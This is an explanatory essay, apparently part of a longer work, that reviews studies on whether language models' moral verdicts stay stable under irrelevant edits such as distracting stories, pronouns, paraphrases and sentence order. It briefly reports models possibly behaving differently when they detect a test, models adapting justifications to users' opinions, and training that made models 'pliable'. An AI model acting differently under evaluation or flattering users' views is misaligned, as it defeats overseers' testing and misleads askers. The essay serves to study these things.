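Two studies, by Shaw and colleagues and by Kilov and colleagues, used the same distracting stories but came to opposite conclusions. Shaw and colleagues collected 30 short texts and 30 images, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. In one unpleasant text, a drunk, foul-smelling stranger grabs your sleeve outside a railway station. The researchers placed each text ahead of a choice between two actions, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run driver. The table shows the average probability that a model chose the action that follows the moral rules, in 687 scenarios with a clear right choice.

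| Model | No story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

The unpleasant stories lowered Llama's figure by about 30 points, or 31% of its original value. But neutral stories, such as one about brushing your hair after a party, also lowered it by 20.5 points. Most of the drop therefore came from adding any story, and only about 9 points came from the unpleasantness. Without the neutral stories for comparison, a tester would have attributed the whole drop to emotion.

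GPT-4.1's answers barely changed on these clear choices, but they changed more in another test that asked whether everyday actions were good, acceptable or wrong. There, neutral stories raised the average probability of "It's wrong" from 29.0% to 35.5%, and unpleasant ones raised it to 32.8%.

Kilov and colleagues added the same texts to the cases for which models listed features, and also tried irrelevant details and unrelated chat histories. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did not have to choose an action, and their lists stayed similar in meaning.

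The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. An adviser could list the missing money, the sick child and the risk of retaliation with or without a sad story, yet give the child more weight after reading the story. Its verdict would change while its list stayed the same, so both studies could be right about the same model.

The models also differed. Three of the four in the table are small (3 or 4 billion parameters), while Kilov and colleagues mostly used much larger models and let them reason at length before answering. Shaw and colleagues found that reasoning reduced the effect of the stories without eliminating it. When Kilov and colleagues tried a model with only 0.5 billion parameters, its lists changed much more. Both studies' results are consistent with small models being easier to distract.

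The third difference is how much change each study tolerated. Kilov and colleagues compared lists using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. Lists for the original and distracting versions scored 0.80 to 0.86 on average. To pass, a model had to beat its average score for lists about unrelated cases, which was between 0.57 and 0.69. This threshold is low, because even a list with a serious omission could resemble the original far more than it resembles a list for an unrelated case. A stricter threshold would be the similarity between two lists the model writes for the same case. A score of 0.85 between the original and distracting versions would suggest that the distraction had changed something if those two lists scored 0.95, but not if they also scored 0.85.

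One could settle the disagreement directly by asking the same large models for both a list and a verdict on every case, with and without the stories.

Stable lists can also be incomplete. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, had people compare answers from six earlier models with answers from non-expert humans. No model did worse than the humans on dilemmas from published research, but several were significantly worse at finding the relevant features in new scenarios that mixed them with irrelevant detail. A model that overlooks the same consideration every time would pass a stability test but do badly in this comparison.

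### Pronouns and gender

In the expense-claims case, the asker will probably reveal the colleague's sex by writing "he" or "she". Fernandes and colleagues tested whether such words affect moral judgements. They wrote 27 versions of each of their 550 sentences, 14,850 in all, and asked nine models to label each version fair or unfair.

Changing "woman" to "man" lowered the share of sentences labelled fair in every model, by between 2.4 and 14.0 percentage points. Most models labelled sentences about non-binary people fair even more often. GPT-4o mini, for example, labelled these fair 9.8 points more often than sentences about men. Some effects of grammar were larger. Llama 3.2 3B labelled sentences about "he", "she" or "they" fair 36.3 points more often than sentences about "you".

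The researchers ran the models with random sampling set to its minimum and did not measure a noise floor. But noise would not favour women over men in nine models, so the results are good evidence of bias. The size of that bias is harder to apply to advice, because the test used single sentences about what someone deserves, with no details that could outweigh a pronoun. Some versions were also awkward, such as "They, a non-binary person, deserve a raise", and models may react to unusual phrasing as well as to gender.

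### Paraphrased instructions to agents

Agents are models that act on a user's behalf through software tools. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine models in three simulated jobs. In one, the agent worked in technical support and had to decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. The other two concerned a chemical leak and a bank customer's question about data policies.

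The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario and varied the stakes over five levels. They ran each combination 100 times and recorded how often the model took a particular action. If a model takes the action half the time, its measured rate will vary between paraphrases by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 points. Their measure of stability subtracts this expected variation, so it accounts for chance in action rates as a noise floor does in flip rates.

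The largest differences between paraphrases were too big to be due to chance. At one level of one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rates for different paraphrases were 99 percentage points apart. GPT-5.4's largest gap was 97 points, and eight of the nine models had at least one gap of more than 50. These are each model's largest gaps across 15 combinations of scenario and level, so typical gaps were smaller. Treating them as inconsistency also relies on the researchers' judgement that the paraphrases preserved every relevant fact. Still, for some of these models, a developer who tested only one paraphrase could have got a very different result with another.

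Varying the stakes tested whether the models were sensitive to them. As the extra cost of the plan rose from a small fee to half the customer's monthly pension, Claude Sonnet's rate of recommending the plan fell from 96% to 2%. GPT-5.4's rate fell at first but rose again at the highest cost, and that rise is hard to justify.

The researchers also wrote versions in which everyone involved agreed on what to do. In the bank scenario, Claude Sonnet almost always gave the customer details of the data policy when the right choice was disputed. When everyone agreed, it chose the agreed option in only about 72% of cases. In some runs it still chose to give the details after the legal team had said that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online. A test that included only irrelevant changes would not have revealed this rigidity.

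Good results in one scenario did not predict good results in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro got an overall score of 0.99 out of 1 for the chemical leak but 0.21 for the bank. Shelly Kagan's objection to generalising from a single pair of moral cases therefore also applies to testing. A developer who wants an adviser to handle workplace fraud, family disputes and medical decisions should test it on all three.

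Libert and colleagues warn that training a model to raise their score could push it towards rigid rules. They therefore recommend using the score to check models rather than to train them.

### What a pass leaves open

A pass applies only to the kinds of edit and the version of the model that the developer tested. If an adviser gives the same verdict on both versions of all 500 pairs, its flip rate on similar pairs is probably below 0.6%. That bound doesn't cover changes in dialect or stored memories, or a retelling from the colleague's side. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models that are stable under trivial edits may still respond to a change in point of view.

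Averaging over order can make an adviser look more stable than it is. Many studies present options in both orders and average the results, which *Do large language models rank moral values?* describes as standard practice. This stops order from distorting the other results, but the adviser's answers still depend on order. Suppose an adviser says "report it" 90% of the time when the missing money comes first and 10% of the time when the colleague's sick child does. The average is 50%, but each person who asks describes the case in only one order, and so has either a 90% or a 10% chance of being told to report it.

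Passing a test with one-word verdicts doesn't show that a model's full replies would pass, and automatic scoring of full replies can miss differences, as it could in the training study by Demir and colleagues. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Tennant and colleagues raise this possibility for Claude Opus 4.6, whose reply to the hotel guest pointed out that each new message added another reason to do nothing. Real reports, used with the askers' permission and without their names, would be harder to recognise as a test than invented ones.

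A perfectly consistent adviser can still give bad advice. For example, it might tell everyone with firm evidence to denounce the colleague in front of the whole office, and tell everyone else to forget about it. This adviser could pass all six steps, because it ignores the asker's sex and the order of the sentences and responds to the strength of the evidence in the right direction. But its advice might humiliate the colleague and expose the asker to retaliation.

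*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) measures consistency and validity separately. To test consistency, it checks whether verdicts stay the same when the options are reversed. Its tests of validity include whether a model resists a user's one-sided framing and whether it finds the accepted moral of a fable. The paper reports that models trained with rewards they gave to their own moral arguments became more decisive but also "pliable". A developer therefore needs someone to judge the advice itself, such as an employment lawyer who can say whether the anonymous channel protects people at this firm.

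### What a failure may mean

Tennant and colleagues compare a model that changes its moral verdict after an irrelevant edit to one that outputs 3 + 1 = 4 but 1 + 3 = 5. They argue that in both cases the inconsistency shows that the reasoning is flawed, without anyone having to read it. But at least one of the two sums must be wrong, whereas both options in a close moral dilemma may be acceptable. If they are, an adviser that recommends one option to some people and the other to the rest gives nobody bad advice, though it should tell them that the choice is close.

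Demaree-Cotton makes a more general objection in *Analyzing debunking arguments in moral psychology*. She is responding to the philosopher Joshua May's discussion of whether irrelevant influences such as disgust or wording undermine moral beliefs. May assumes that a defective process produced someone's belief if they would have believed something different without the irrelevant factor. Demaree-Cotton disagrees, because the factor may have changed how carefully the person thought or which relevant facts they noticed.

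In Demaree-Cotton's example, an experimenter makes her angry before she reads a story about possible wrongdoing. The anger makes the subject seem important, so she thinks carefully about the victim and concludes that the main character acted wrongly. If the experimenter had made her cheerful instead, she would have daydreamed and decided that the character had probably done nothing wrong. Her belief depends on an irrelevant mood, but it is justified because she reached it by reasoning carefully about relevant facts. Demaree-Cotton argues that to show a belief is unjustified, a critic has to show how the irrelevant factor produced it, not just that the factor had a large effect.

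The same thing could happen with the expense claims. Suppose the adviser recommends the anonymous channel when the asker mentions the risk of retaliation last, but recommends reporting openly when the asker mentions it first. Mentioning the risk last may make the adviser more likely to consider it. The advice to use the anonymous channel would then rest on a good reason, even though the order of the sentences affected whether the adviser considered that reason.

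This defends one piece of advice, but not the adviser that gave it. Demaree-Cotton asks whether a particular belief is justified, while a developer needs an adviser that works for everyone who writes to it. An adviser that overlooks the risk of retaliation whenever that risk is mentioned first will give some people dangerous advice. The failed test reveals a real fault, which is that the adviser misses relevant facts. Training it to treat order as irrelevant may not fix that, and could even make it overlook the risk in both versions.

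A tester can look for this fault by checking whether both replies mention the risk. This is only a clue, because an adviser may mention a fact without using it. Tennant and colleagues found that models also adapted their justifications to the user's opinion. A better check is to add the same question to both versions: "How likely is retaliation, and how should that affect what I do?" If the verdicts now agree, the adviser had probably overlooked the risk in one version, and the developer could have it go through the relevant facts before making a recommendation. If the verdicts still differ, order is probably affecting how much weight the adviser gives to facts it has noticed.
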